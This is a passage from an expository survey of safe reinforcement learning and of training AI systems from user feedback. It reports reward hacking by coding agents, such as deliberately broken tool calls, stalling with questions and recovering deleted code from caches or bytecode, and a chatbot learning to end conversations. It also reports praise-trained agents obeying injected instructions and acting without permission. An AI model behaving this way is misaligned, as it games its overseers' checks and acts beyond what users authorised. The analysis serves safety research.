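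$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\, \max_\pi \; J^r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J^c(\pi) - c_{\max}\big)$$

The algorithm updates the policy to increase this expression at the current value of λ. It then raises λ if the cost was above the limit and lowers λ if the cost was below it.

Suppose a home robot can take a fast route worth 10 points, which passes too close to a person, or a slow route worth 6 points, which keeps a safe distance. The limit is an average of 0.1 close passes per trip. The best permitted policy takes the fast route once in ten trips and averages 6.4 points. The algorithm subtracts λ points for each close pass, so it has to find λ = 4, where the two routes are equally attractive. If λ starts at zero and each update adds a tenth of the excess over the limit, λ rises by 0.09 at a time and takes 45 updates to pass 4. With 1,000 trips per update, the robot will have passed too close to someone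 45,000 times by then. The developer can start at λ = 10 instead, but then the robot takes only the slow route for the first 600 updates.

The budget therefore applies to the policy that training should end with and gives little protection during training. It also limits only the average, so a budget of 0.1 permits one close pass in ten trips. That rate may be acceptable for entering someone's personal space but not for collisions. The method is better suited to small, frequent costs than to accidents that must never happen.

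The agent also needs a cost function, and nobody can write down every kind of aggressive lane change, so Chirra and colleagues learn the function from feedback. Between rounds of practice, an evaluator watches selected runs in segments and marks a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happened in it. To learn which steps were unsafe, the algorithm gives each step the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier on single steps. This avoids calculating a segment's chance of being safe by multiplying the chances for its steps. If each of 50 steps has a 99% chance of being safe, the product is 61%, and for long segments it gets close to zero and makes training unstable. A harmless step is sometimes labeled unsafe, but with enough data it should mostly appear in safe segments. The classifier treats a step as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

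If the evaluator notices every danger, the only errors are overly cautious ones. A doorway that the robot crosses just before most collisions may wrongly count as unsafe, but an unsafe step never appears in a segment marked safe. This protection disappears if the evaluator overlooks some danger more than half the time. The learned cost of that danger is then zero, so the agent can run into it without using any of its budget.

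In simulated robot and driving tasks, this method did about as well as methods that knew the true cost function. It also reduced the evaluator's work by presenting only runs with enough unfamiliar states. But the evaluator judges runs only after they happen, so on a real road people would be exposed to an aggressive lane change before the evaluator could judge it.

Safety limits might also come from comparisons made by many users. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) assumes that users want different things but agree on what is unsafe. If personal taste changes a clip's score by at most one point per step and a clip lasts 50 steps, a shared penalty of more than 100 points for unsafe clips makes every user prefer any safe clip to any unsafe one. A reward model trained on enough of their comparisons will then rank safe clips higher.

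Adding this learned reward to the reward for a new task can pull the agent away from the new goal, because the model has also learned the majority's tastes. Lin and Brown simulated a crowd in which people who preferred a target speed of 0 to a target speed of 5 supplied ten times as much data as the others. The resulting model rewarded the majority's preferred behaviour too much. Their alternative is to learn a set of skills from the comparisons and train a second policy to choose among them for the new task. This reduced safety costs substantially without an explicit safety reward. However, the assumption that everyone agrees on safety is hard to accept for a real product, since users disagree even about whether a coding assistant should confirm deletions.

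### Judging behaviour before it happens

A person can recognise a crash in a video even if the crash never happened. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) used this idea in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* to build a method named ReQueST. It starts with a dynamics model, a neural network that simulates the environment by predicting what the agent will observe after each action. The model can learn from random behaviour or from safe demonstrations by people.

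ReQueST then uses the simulator to generate four kinds of clip for a person to label as good, neutral or unsafe. In the first kind, several copies of the reward model predict different rewards, so a label is likely to be informative. The second has a very high predicted reward and may expose reward hacking. The third has a very low predicted reward and provides examples of dangerous behaviour. The fourth differs from everything the person has labelled so far. The search also includes a term that keeps the clips realistic, because they can become incomprehensible without it. The reward model learns from the labels, and the process repeats until the person is satisfied with its predictions.

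The agent acts in the real environment only after this. It uses model predictive control, which means it simulates many possible action sequences, starts the one with the highest predicted reward, and plans again a little later.

The first tests used simulated users. In one, the agent had to reach a goal on a flat map and avoid a trap, but it started near the goal in practice and near the trap in the final test. Methods that learned from real practice never discovered the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. Leike and Reddy (2019) report in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* that ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe states and had a crash rate of zero.

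Rahtz and colleagues then tried the method with real people in a three-dimensional world, where an agent collected apples on a platform with no walls. Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the platform without falling off, which provided 160 hours of data for the dynamics model. One contractor spent ten more hours watching simulated clips and drawing reward curves that rated the behaviour from moment to moment. The researchers still needed to add a hand-written bonus for eating an apple, because the curves rewarded closeness to apples and the best policy would otherwise have been to walk up to one and stand there.

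Training the ReQueST agent involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, and contractors caused all of those falls by making mistakes while exploring. The ordinary agent fell more than 900 times even in its best case, but it ended up more capable. It collected all three apples, while the ReQueST agent averaged two.

In a second world, the agent's reward depended on the distance between two blocks, and touching them counted as unsafe. The ordinary agent pushed the blocks apart, which locked in a high reward, and it barely learned to collect apples. ReQueST was the only method that learned the task, because people had rated simulated contact with the blocks as bad.

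The method depends on the simulator being accurate where it matters. Modelling one small platform took 160 hours, and a family kitchen with a dog in it would be far harder. People also need to recognise the danger in a clip, or at least its approach. Rahtz and colleagues mention a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where a viewer would see almost no warning before the cup broke. They suggest practising with plastic cups and hoping that the lesson carries over.

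For an agent already in use, a learned simulator looks most promising as a way to screen new behaviour. Developers can train the simulator on old logs, and people can judge the updated policy there before it acts in the real world. But the logs come mostly from ordinary operation, so the simulator will be least reliable in the unusual situations that cause accidents.

### Shields and controllers with fixed limits

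Some limits don't need to be learned. A shield is a separate program that checks each proposed action against a written rule and replaces any action that would break it. Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Their shields combine a formal statement of what must never happen with a simplified model of the environment. They permit only actions that leave the agent a safe way to continue.

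That last condition matters because intervening just before the harm is often too late. Suppose the Tern drives at 0.6 metres per second, brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared and needs a tenth of a second to react. It travels 6 cm before it starts to brake and another 36 cm before it stops. A rule that triggers 10 cm from a person will therefore fail, but one that triggers at 42 cm will work if the person is standing still.

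Unlike a learned blocker, a shield needs no examples of accidents, and it doesn't have accidental gaps like the one in Road Runner. But its protection is limited by its rule and its sensors. A shield based on distance won't help if the sensors can't see a glass table, and it can't detect that a mug is full of hot tea. For a coding assistant, the equivalent is an access right. An assistant without a password for the live database can't delete it, whatever its policy proposes, but it can still delete the wrong file in a folder it is allowed to edit.

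Robots often enforce such limits in the controller, the program that turns the policy's requests into motor commands. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe a good example in their system HIL-SERL. Ten times a second, the policy chooses a target position for the arm. A controller running a thousand times a second then pulls the arm towards the target as a damped spring would. Leaving aside two correction terms, the force is

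$$F = k_p\, e + k_d\, \dot e, \qquad |e| \le \Delta$$

where e is the distance between the arm and its target, ė is how fast that distance changes, and k_p and k_d set the stiffness and damping. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, a target 20 cm inside a table would make the spring term press with 200 newtons, roughly the weight of a 20 kg suitcase. The controller therefore treats the target as no more than Δ away. If Δ is 1 cm, the spring term can't exceed 10 newtons, however badly the policy chooses. A softer spring would also reduce the force, but it would make the arm less accurate.

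This limit lets a robot experiment while it touches delicate parts. It doesn't cover two of HIL-SERL's fast tasks, flipping an object in a pan and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, because the policy commands forces directly in those. Also, a force of 10 newtons can still injure someone if the robot is holding a knife.

People can also teach a robot where a limit lies. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use a robot that plans ahead under a safety rule g_θ(ξ) ≤ 0, where ξ is the planned movement and g_θ is a weighted sum of features. The designer chooses the features, which might include the tilt of a tray or the distance to a person, but the weights θ are unknown at first. The planner adds the term −γ ln(−g_θ(ξ)) to the objective it minimizes, where γ is a small positive number. This term grows to infinity as a plan approaches the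 boundary, so the robot stays on the safe side of the boundary given by its current estimate of θ.

The user watches the robot and pushes it, for example left or right, when it seems to be heading for trouble. Xie and colleagues use only the direction of the push, since people are bad at judging its size and tend to overshoot. They assume that the push leads towards safety, so their algorithm discards the weights that are inconsistent with that direction. If each correction removed a third of the remaining possibilities, only 0.03% would be left after 20 corrections. The set of weights that would satisfy the user has a definite size, so the number of corrections is limited. Either the robot finds an acceptable rule, or the algorithm reports that no combination of its features matches what the user wants. After a few tens of corrections, a real robot arm learned to pour water while moving.

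The ability to report failure is valuable because most learning methods would settle on a bad rule instead. But the guarantee assumes that people push in the right direction. A user who panics and pushes the wrong way may rule out the correct rule. The robot can also leave the safe region while it is still learning, so the user has an emergency stop.

### What an override teaches

Stops and overrides prevent harm, but they also change the data the agent learns from. The standard analysis is *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong. In their example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or do the more valuable job of carrying boxes in from outside. Its owner brings it inside whenever it rains. The robot may learn to stay indoors, even though its owner never wanted that.

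Whether interruptions change what a robot learns to prefer depends on its learning rule. Suppose a robot earns 6 points for sorting indoors and 10 for going outside to carry boxes, but its owner interrupts half of the trips outside, and those trips earn nothing. An algorithm called Sarsa judges a decision by what the robot actually did next, including the forced return, so it values going outside at 5 and prefers to stay in. Q-learning judges the decision by the best action available next, whether or not the robot took it, so it still values going outside at 10. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, roughly, interruptions don't stop it from learning what would be best without them. They proved that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa lacks it, though a modified Sarsa has it. The proofs require that the agent sometimes goes uninterrupted so that it can keep exploring,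 which is hard to allow when the interruption prevents an injury.

In other cases the agent *should* learn from the stop. If the owner grabs the robot because it is about to knock over a child, an agent that ignores the interruption loses valuable feedback. Saunders and colleagues penalized their blocked agents for this reason, as did Abel and colleagues in their lava grid. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, mention a related method, RLIF, which gives the agent a negative reward when a human intervention starts. In the rain example, however, a penalty of 5 points for each interruption would strengthen the unwanted lesson by lowering the value of going outside from 5 to 2.5 under Sarsa.

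The robot's designers therefore need to know why the person intervened. The easiest way to find out is to ask, perhaps with one button for "that was wrong" and another for "not now". Xie and colleagues interpret the emergency stop in another way, treating everything the robot did before it as safe. That is reasonable if the user was paying attention, but someone who was looking at the stove could have missed an earlier unsafe action.

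An agent that is penalised for interruptions can also avoid the penalty without stopping the harmful behaviour, by making interruptions less likely. For instance, it might move too fast for anyone to react. This is one reason to prevent feedback from changing how the agent responds to the stop button.

Human help can also make the agent overconfident. If an operator rescues the robot from every awkward position and finishes the task, awkward positions lead to success in the training data. Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly giving long interventions that end in success, because the agent then overestimates how good its situation is and training can become unstable. They recommend making short, specific corrections and then letting the robot continue on its own.

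### Robots that learn from corrections

With such corrections, real robots now learn difficult tasks quickly. In HIL-SERL, an operator first demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times, then watches the robot practise and takes over with a hand-held controller when it gets stuck or is about to make a mistake. The learning algorithm stores these takeovers with the demonstrations and uses them heavily. Operators intervened often at first but hardly at all by the end of training, which took between one and two and a half hours for most tasks and six hours for fitting a timing belt. In the final tests, the robots succeeded every time on tasks such as inserting memory cards and assembling a shelf. Robots that only imitated people had an average success rate of about 50%.

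*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence applied corrections to a much larger model, which controls a stationary pair of arms from camera images and written instructions. The robot attempts a task, people record whether it succeeded, and an expert sometimes takes over by remote control. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. For training, each action is labelled positive or negative, depending on whether it made enough progress toward success. When the robot is in use, the model is prompted to produce a positive action. On the hardest tasks, this method more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours.

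This scheme treats every human correction as positive, assuming that experts always correct well. If an expert saves a falling cup with a violent jerk, the robot learns that the jerk was good. Amin and colleagues themselves say that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. They take more care to prevent drift, restarting each round of training from the original pre-trained checkpoint with all the data collected for the task so far, so that errors in the weights don't carry over from one round to the next.

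They measure success and speed. Some accidents, such as spilling the coffee, count as failures, but a robot that bumps hard into the machine and still delivers the drink gets a full score. Judging whether learning was safe also requires counting the violations that occur during it.

By October 2026, researchers had automated most of the corrections as well. The system that Lin and colleagues describe repeatedly chooses among the learning policy, a controller that steers the arm back towards a demonstrated path, and a scripted program for the task. It receives a small penalty each time it uses the controller or the program, so it stops using them as the policy improves. At regular intervals it also runs the policy without help to test it, and it shortens these trials if the arm strays too far or triggers a safety stop. The table gives averages over five tasks on one robot arm. AutoSERL and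 UniIntervene are earlier attempts at automatic correction.

| System | Success rate | Human intervention rate |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

The drop in human intervention from 54% to under 1% saves a lot of work, but it doesn't show that the robot became safer, because people intervene when a robot is stuck as well as when it is dangerous. Lin and colleagues still rely on a person who can take over in an emergency. That person now has almost nothing to do, and people are poor at watching for rare events.

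A laboratory can employ a trained operator to supervise a robot as it learns, but a home-care robot may have only the frail person it serves. Since a robot can learn a new grasp in a couple of hours of supervised practice, the manufacturer of the Tern has little reason to let it experiment in people's homes. Robots in homes can run a tested policy within fixed force limits and record the grasps that fail. Engineers can then train a robot on those grasps in a laboratory before the next monthly update.

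## Turning users' reactions into a reward

Unlike an operator training a robot in a laboratory, whose job is to judge it, people who use a coding assistant or a chatbot are mostly trying to finish their own work. They react by carrying on, complaining or giving up, and a developer who wants to learn from them needs a program that turns these reactions into a numerical reward. Training then pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, including behaviour that the program scores highly by mistake.

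### From Tab to Composer

Tab, the Cursor model that suggests a programmer's next edit, shows the conversion in a simple form. Suppose the company wants a suggestion to appear only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Jackson and colleagues explain that it can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion is worth

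$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

which is positive exactly when p is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the length of a suggestion and of jumps to other places in the code. With this kind of reward, Tab learned when to stay silent as well as what to suggest. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had to ignore far fewer.

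This kind of training needs data from the current policy (on-policy data), because it estimates the effect of a small change in the weights from how often that policy takes each action and what follows. If an old version proposed some kind of edit once in 1,000 requests and the new version proposes it once in 10, the developer could correct for this by counting each old example of that edit 100 times, but a handful of chance reactions could then dominate the update. Old data also contain no reactions to new behaviour. If users were pleased when replies got shorter, training on last month's data will keep making replies shorter even after they have become too short. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint of Tab and collect the data for the next step.

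Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. (The Cursor editor was renamed Grok Build in late November 2026 (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).) In each five-hour cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens, or word fragments, from interactions with the current checkpoint into rewards and uses them to adjust all the model's weights. It deploys the result if tests show that nothing has become significantly worse. The short cycle keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy, but Jackson and colleagues say that the reward is noisy and that they need large batches to see any progress.

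A/B tests compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users over the same period. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the time users wait, fell by 10.3%. The reported results include no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are also close to the reactions used to build the reward, so they are stronger evidence that training moved the reward in the intended direction than that the code got better. None of the three measures would detect a security hole in an edit that the user kept.

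### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to read a file or run a terminal command. Some calls are malformed and can't run. Cursor originally discarded examples with these broken calls from the training data, so a broken call never led to a negative reward. Composer then learned to produce them on purpose when it was likely to fail a task.

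Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of completing a task, and success earns +1 and failure −1. A real attempt earns 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4 on average. Breaking the call earns 0 because the example is discarded, so the agent does better by breaking it. In general, an attempt with a success chance of p earns 2p − 1 on average, so breaking the call earns more than trying on every task the agent would fail more than half the time.

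Training can lead to this behavior without any planning by the policy. Each failure on a hard task makes another attempt less likely, and because the probabilities of all outputs add up to one, other outputs, including broken calls, become more likely. Nothing then makes broken calls less likely again. The effect can be stronger in the many algorithms that subtract the batch's average reward before updating. If that average is +0.5, a hard attempt counts as −0.9, while a discarded example still counts as 0, the same as an average one.

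Discarding examples also hides the damage from anyone tracking average reward. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of 50 easy tasks and 30% of 50 hard ones. If it attempts them all, it completes 60, and its average reward is 0.2. If it breaks the call on every hard task, it completes only 45, but the average reward of the remaining examples rises to 0.8. The warning sign is the share of discarded examples, which rises from zero to half.

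Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1, it is worse than any attempt with some chance of success. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they found this hack.

The second one was less obvious. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wanted it to ask when a request was ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the agent never reached a point where asking another question would lower its reward overall. The editing rate would have dropped steeply if engineers hadn't caught the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour.

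Cursor hasn't published the new formula, but a small penalty for each question would have roughly the right effect. If a kept edit earns +1, a rejected edit −1 and a question 0, the agent should ask whenever its edit has less than a 50% chance of being kept. With a penalty of 0.3 per question, it should ask only below 35%. Too high a penalty would bring back over-eager editing, so the developer would still have to watch both rates. The hack also shows why edit persistence is a weak measure on its own, since an agent that replaces its hardest edits with questions does less of the work but has a larger share of its remaining edits kept.

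Tab's designers chose the score for doing nothing and checked what it would lead to, whereas in Composer, broken calls and questions each got a score by accident. Designers should therefore list every way an episode can end, including crashes, timeouts and a user closing the window, and choose a score for each. Some episodes should be discarded, such as those ended by a failure of the company's own servers, but the decision to discard them should be based on a record that the policy can't influence.

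### Whether real users expose reward hacking sooner

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that the score is wrong. Real users are trying to get something done and won't put up with tricks, so each attempted hack becomes, in effect, a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition.

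That last step is true, but a reward hack by definition means that the reward doesn't capture what users want. Users can expose it only if they notice the behaviour and mind it, and if their annoyance then affects the reward or reaches an engineer. Their annoyance at the broken tool calls did neither, because Cursor was throwing those examples away. Cursor discovered the problem with the clarifying questions through its own monitoring.

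Meta's test of a similar method gives the clearest evidence against the argument. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a chatbot's message a heart. They trained three versions of the chatbot with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and gave the predicted hearts no weight in one version, a small weight in another and a larger weight in the third. Each version answered at least a million live prompts.

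| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% | baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The version with the highest weight had learned to end conversations. Users often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. When a user typed something unclear, this version sometimes said goodbye at every turn. It also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

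People probably didn't enjoy the goodbyes. If two more replies in every hundred contained a goodbye, and those replies were twice as likely as usual to get a heart, the total number of hearts would rise by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must therefore have come from something else, most likely the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues also found. The researchers found the problem by reading the replies, but a company looking only at users' reactions would have released the version with the hack, because it won the live test.

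Simulations can expose hacks too. To train Cursor's Composer 2.5, engineers had an agent delete features from working software and rewarded the model for rebuilding them. In one case, the model found a leftover type-checker cache, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct another company's API. AI monitoring agents helped the engineers find and diagnose both hacks. Nobody's project was at risk, and the engineers could run the same task again.

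Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* also offers some evidence for Cursor's side. In it, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, says the model can sometimes distinguish a fake environment from a real one and tries tricks that earn reward only in the fake one. Training on real use removes the reward for those tricks. It also reveals problems nobody thought to simulate, since a simulated user makes only the complaints its designer gave it.

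How soon complaints reveal a hack also depends on the number of users. Suppose 5% of replies draw a complaint, and a new hack affects 1% of replies and doubles their chance of drawing one. The overall complaint rate would rise from 5% to 5.05%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, a company would need about 3 million replies from each version. Tab handles that many requests in about ten minutes. A company with 10,000 replies a day would need most of a year for each version, and would do better to read a random sample of replies every week.

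So Cursor's argument holds for hacks that annoy people immediately, if the product has a great many users and the company keeps the data that record their annoyance. It doesn't hold for hacks that people like or can't see.

### OpenClaw-RL and the judge model

Composer learns from many users through rules that engineers wrote for one product. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to learn from any conversation. Its main experiments use OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that reads files and runs tools for its user. The assistant runs on the user's computer and sends requests to a model on a server. Each new request includes the reaction to the model's previous turn, either the user's reply or a tool's output.

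A second language model acts as judge. It reads the turn and the user's reaction, and extracts two kinds of signal. The evaluative signal is a score of +1 if the user thanks the assistant or moves on, −1 if the user asks it to redo, change or rephrase something, and 0 if the user's message is unrelated. The system can run the judge several times and take the majority score.

These rules are sensible on average but wrong in some important cases. When a user changes their mind, a good answer gets a bad score. Under its instructions, the judge also treats any tool output without an error as a sign that the action worked. A command that deletes the wrong folder usually runs without an error, so it could earn +1. The user may complain later, but the complaint counts against whichever reply came just before it.

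The directive signal uses the content of the user's reply. If the reply is "you should have checked the file first", the judge writes a short hint, and the system adds it to the original prompt. The system then compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the hint, and trains the model to bring the probabilities without the hint closer to those with it. A remark such as "thanks, looks good" contains no correction, so it produces a score but no hint. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) condition the model directly on the user's follow-up message, with no ratings or reward model, and report better instruction-following after training on real conversations.

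OpenClaw-RL adds the two signals together in one loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

$$\mathcal{L} = w_{\text{score}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{score}} + w_{\text{hint}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hint}}$$

Both weights are 1 by default. The first term makes every token of a turn more likely after a score of +1 and less likely after −1. The second treats tokens individually. For each of the four tokens v that the model considered most likely at some point in its answer, it computes

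$$A_v = w_v \cdot \mathrm{clip}\big(\ln p_{\text{hint}}(v) - \ln p_{\text{old}}(v),\; -C,\; C\big)$$

where p_old and p_hint are the token's probabilities without and with the hint, and w_v is the token's share of the old probability among the four. A positive A_v makes the token more likely.

The clip matters because a hint can change some tokens' probabilities a lot. If a token's probability rises from 5% to 60%, the difference in logarithms is ln 12, or about 2.5. With C = 1, the value used in the personal-assistant experiments, the system counts this as 1, the same as a rise by a factor of 2.7. A second clip removes the incentive to lower a token's probability by more than 20% or raise it by more than 28% in one update.

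In a separate experiment with mathematics problems and tools, answers kept getting longer because the reward didn't discourage length. By the end of training, half the answers hit the length limit without the first clip, compared with a fifth with it. The choice of hint also affects stability. The judge writes up to three hints, and the system picks the one that least changes the model's list of likely tokens. With a larger model, this cut the average time to adapt from 16.1 sessions with a randomly chosen hint to 12.5.

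For the main test, a language model played three users: a student who didn't want homework answers to look machine-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. None of them stated their preference in the first message. Wang, Chen and colleagues counted how many sessions passed before the assistant's first answer satisfied the user's preference three times in a row. The table gives averages over the three users and five trials. Mem0 and Cognee are systems that store what they learn outside the model.

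| Method | Sessions with one shared model | Sessions with a separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

The combined method adapted fastest, but its advantage over stored memory came from pooling the three users. With a separate model for each user, it needed 15.0 sessions, about the same as the memory systems. So a developer who wants separate personal assistants gains almost no speed by changing the weights, and loses the ability to read and delete what the assistant learned.

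The preferences were also easy to measure. The grading counted as detailed if it reached 100 tokens, and the comments counted as friendly if they contained phrases such as "well done!" The measure didn't cover whether the comments were right, which would presumably matter to a real person. Real people are also less consistent than these rules.

### What OpenClaw-RL left untested

Wang, Chen and colleagues report how fast the assistant adapts, how stable training is, how long the answers get and how well other agents complete their tasks. They report no tests of whether, after learning, the assistant still refuses harmful requests, resists instructions planted in files, or keeps one user's information from another. They also don't test what happens when feedback is false. They name poisoned feedback and privacy as open problems. The system runs a training step after every 16 samples and puts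 the new weights into use immediately, without the checks that Cursor makes on each checkpoint.

In October 2026, Wang, Liu and colleagues ran one of the missing tests in *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution*. They tested whether ordinary praise makes an agent easier to hijack through indirect prompt injection, in which a third party hides an instruction in something the agent reads. During training, a simulated user asked the agent OpenClaw to read a file or message and carry out the task described in it, and thanked the agent when it did. In the test, the user asked only for a summary or report of the contents, which included a similar instruction the user hadn't approved.

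After 64 updates with OpenClaw-RL, the average attack success rate across five tasks had risen for all three models, from 1.2% to 18.5% for Qwen3.8-27B, from 7.2% to 46.5% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 3.0% to 6.0% for Inkling-Small. The rate rose in only 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. In one task, the share of planted instructions that GPT-OSS-120B followed jumped from 27.5% after 24 updates to 75% after 32.

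The user's thanks in this experiment were deserved, because the agent had done tasks the user asked for. But every training example included permission, so nothing in the data showed the agent that permission mattered. Wang, Liu and colleagues confirmed this with a second system, MetaClaw, which writes skills as text and does not change the model's weights. Its attack rate on one task rose from 0% to 35.8%. Adding ordinary reading sessions, with no instruction in the file, barely changed the rate (35.0%). Adding sessions in which the file contained an instruction and the user praised the agent for not acting on it lowered the rate to 5.8%.

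So a developer has to look for wrong feedback and for situations the feedback doesn't cover. The experiments used short series of scripted conversations, and months of varied use might supply some of the missing contrast. But users would have to notice when an agent had correctly done nothing, which people rarely praise.

Users may not notice the failures either. In one task with MetaClaw, a smaller model's success at delivering a summary rose from 44.2% to 97.5%, so its users would have been much happier. But it was also adding a colleague to a channel without permission in 62.5% of conversations.

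### Silence and the people who never rate

About 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot get a heart. A heart's meaning is fairly clear, but hearts come from few people and cluster in certain kinds of conversation, such as companionship and personal writing.

Han and colleagues labelled every message without a heart as 0, the same label they would give to a message that users disliked. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is a mistake, because users who like an answer may not react to it. Only satisfied users copy an answer, so if p is the chance that a user likes it and t is the chance that a satisfied user copies it, the copy rate is p × t.

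Suppose users like 80% of a chatbot's factual answers and 80% of its casual conversation. Satisfied users copy half of the factual answers but only 5% of the conversation. The copy rates are then 40% and 4%. A reward model that takes silence for dislike will conclude that people like the factual answers ten times as much, and the policy will learn to turn conversations into something worth copying. In fact, most of the silent users were satisfied. The share is

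$$\frac{p\,(1 - t)}{1 - p\,t}$$

which comes to 67% for the factual answers and 79% for the conversation.

Wang, Yang and colleagues train two predictors together. One predicts whether a user liked a response, and the other predicts whether the user would react at all. They tested this on existing ratings, hiding most of them to imitate users who don't react. On one dataset, a reward model that treated silence as dislike explained 15% of the variation in people's real preferences, while their reward model explained 52%. Chatbots trained with their reward model also did better on safety tests. One model's score on HarmBench, which tests responses to harmful requests, rose from 0.84 to 0.93.

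The correction can't determine from an answer's copy rate alone how many users liked it, however much data is logged. A copy rate of 4% could mean that 80% of users liked the answer and 5% of those copied it, or that only 4% liked it and all of them copied it. The method has to tell these cases apart by generalising from other responses, and the proof that it is unbiased assumes that it does so correctly. A developer can check this assumption by asking a small random sample of users whether an answer was good. The sample should be random because people who volunteer ratings differ from those who don't. Some of the people asked will ignore the question, so the developer should also compare respondents' and non-respondents' use of the product, such as how often they rephrase a request or abandon a task.

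A system can also learn from people who never rate its output by looking at what they do with it. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code completion tool used by more than 10,000 people a day at Tencent Cloud. When the tool makes a suggestion, the system records the code just before and after the cursor. Once the programmer has moved on, it treats whatever is now between those two pieces of code as the correct answer. A language model trims this to a suitable length, and filters remove passwords and malicious patterns. The tool then learns to produce the programmer's version directly.

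Over five months, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of all code that came from the tool also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so the gain didn't come simply from making fewer suggestions. Training could easily have reduced the number of suggestions, because it included examples where the right completion is empty. When Dong and colleagues included too many of these, the model became biased toward empty completions. With 50,000 examples, a ratio of one empty example to ten others worked best.

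The code that programmers leave behind isn't always good. Dong and colleagues worry that their system would treat quick fixes that someone meant to replace later as ideal answers. Waiting longer would catch some of these fixes, but it makes the cause of a good or bad result harder to find. If a program fails after three weeks of work, any of several hundred suggestions could be responsible.

Waiting also conflicts with the need for on-policy data. If a developer waited a week to see whether an edit survived, the result would apply to a version of the model that was 33 updates old. Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for longer, with users returning every few hours to judge a finished piece of work. Those judgements will be clearer but less frequent.

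It therefore makes sense to train on the quick reactions and use the slow ones to check the reward. Suppose a developer records which edits earned a high reward in the first hour, then checks a month later which ones programmers have reverted or blamed for a fault. If the high-reward edits have done no better than the rest, the reward is measuring something other than good code, and the developer should stop training on it until someone finds out what.

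## When users approve of what harms them

An agent may learn something that harms its users even when every thumbs up is sincere and recorded correctly. Users can mislead the agent without deliberately poisoning the feedback, because they like agreement, judge before they know how things turned out, and can't see everything the agent did.

### Why sincere approval misleads

A sycophantic model agrees with its users or flatters them when it should correct them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people reward this in three datasets of people's choices between replies. A language model graded how strongly each reply challenged or validated the user's claim. In HH-RLHF, paid crowdworkers chose the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points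 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects the views of people in five countries.

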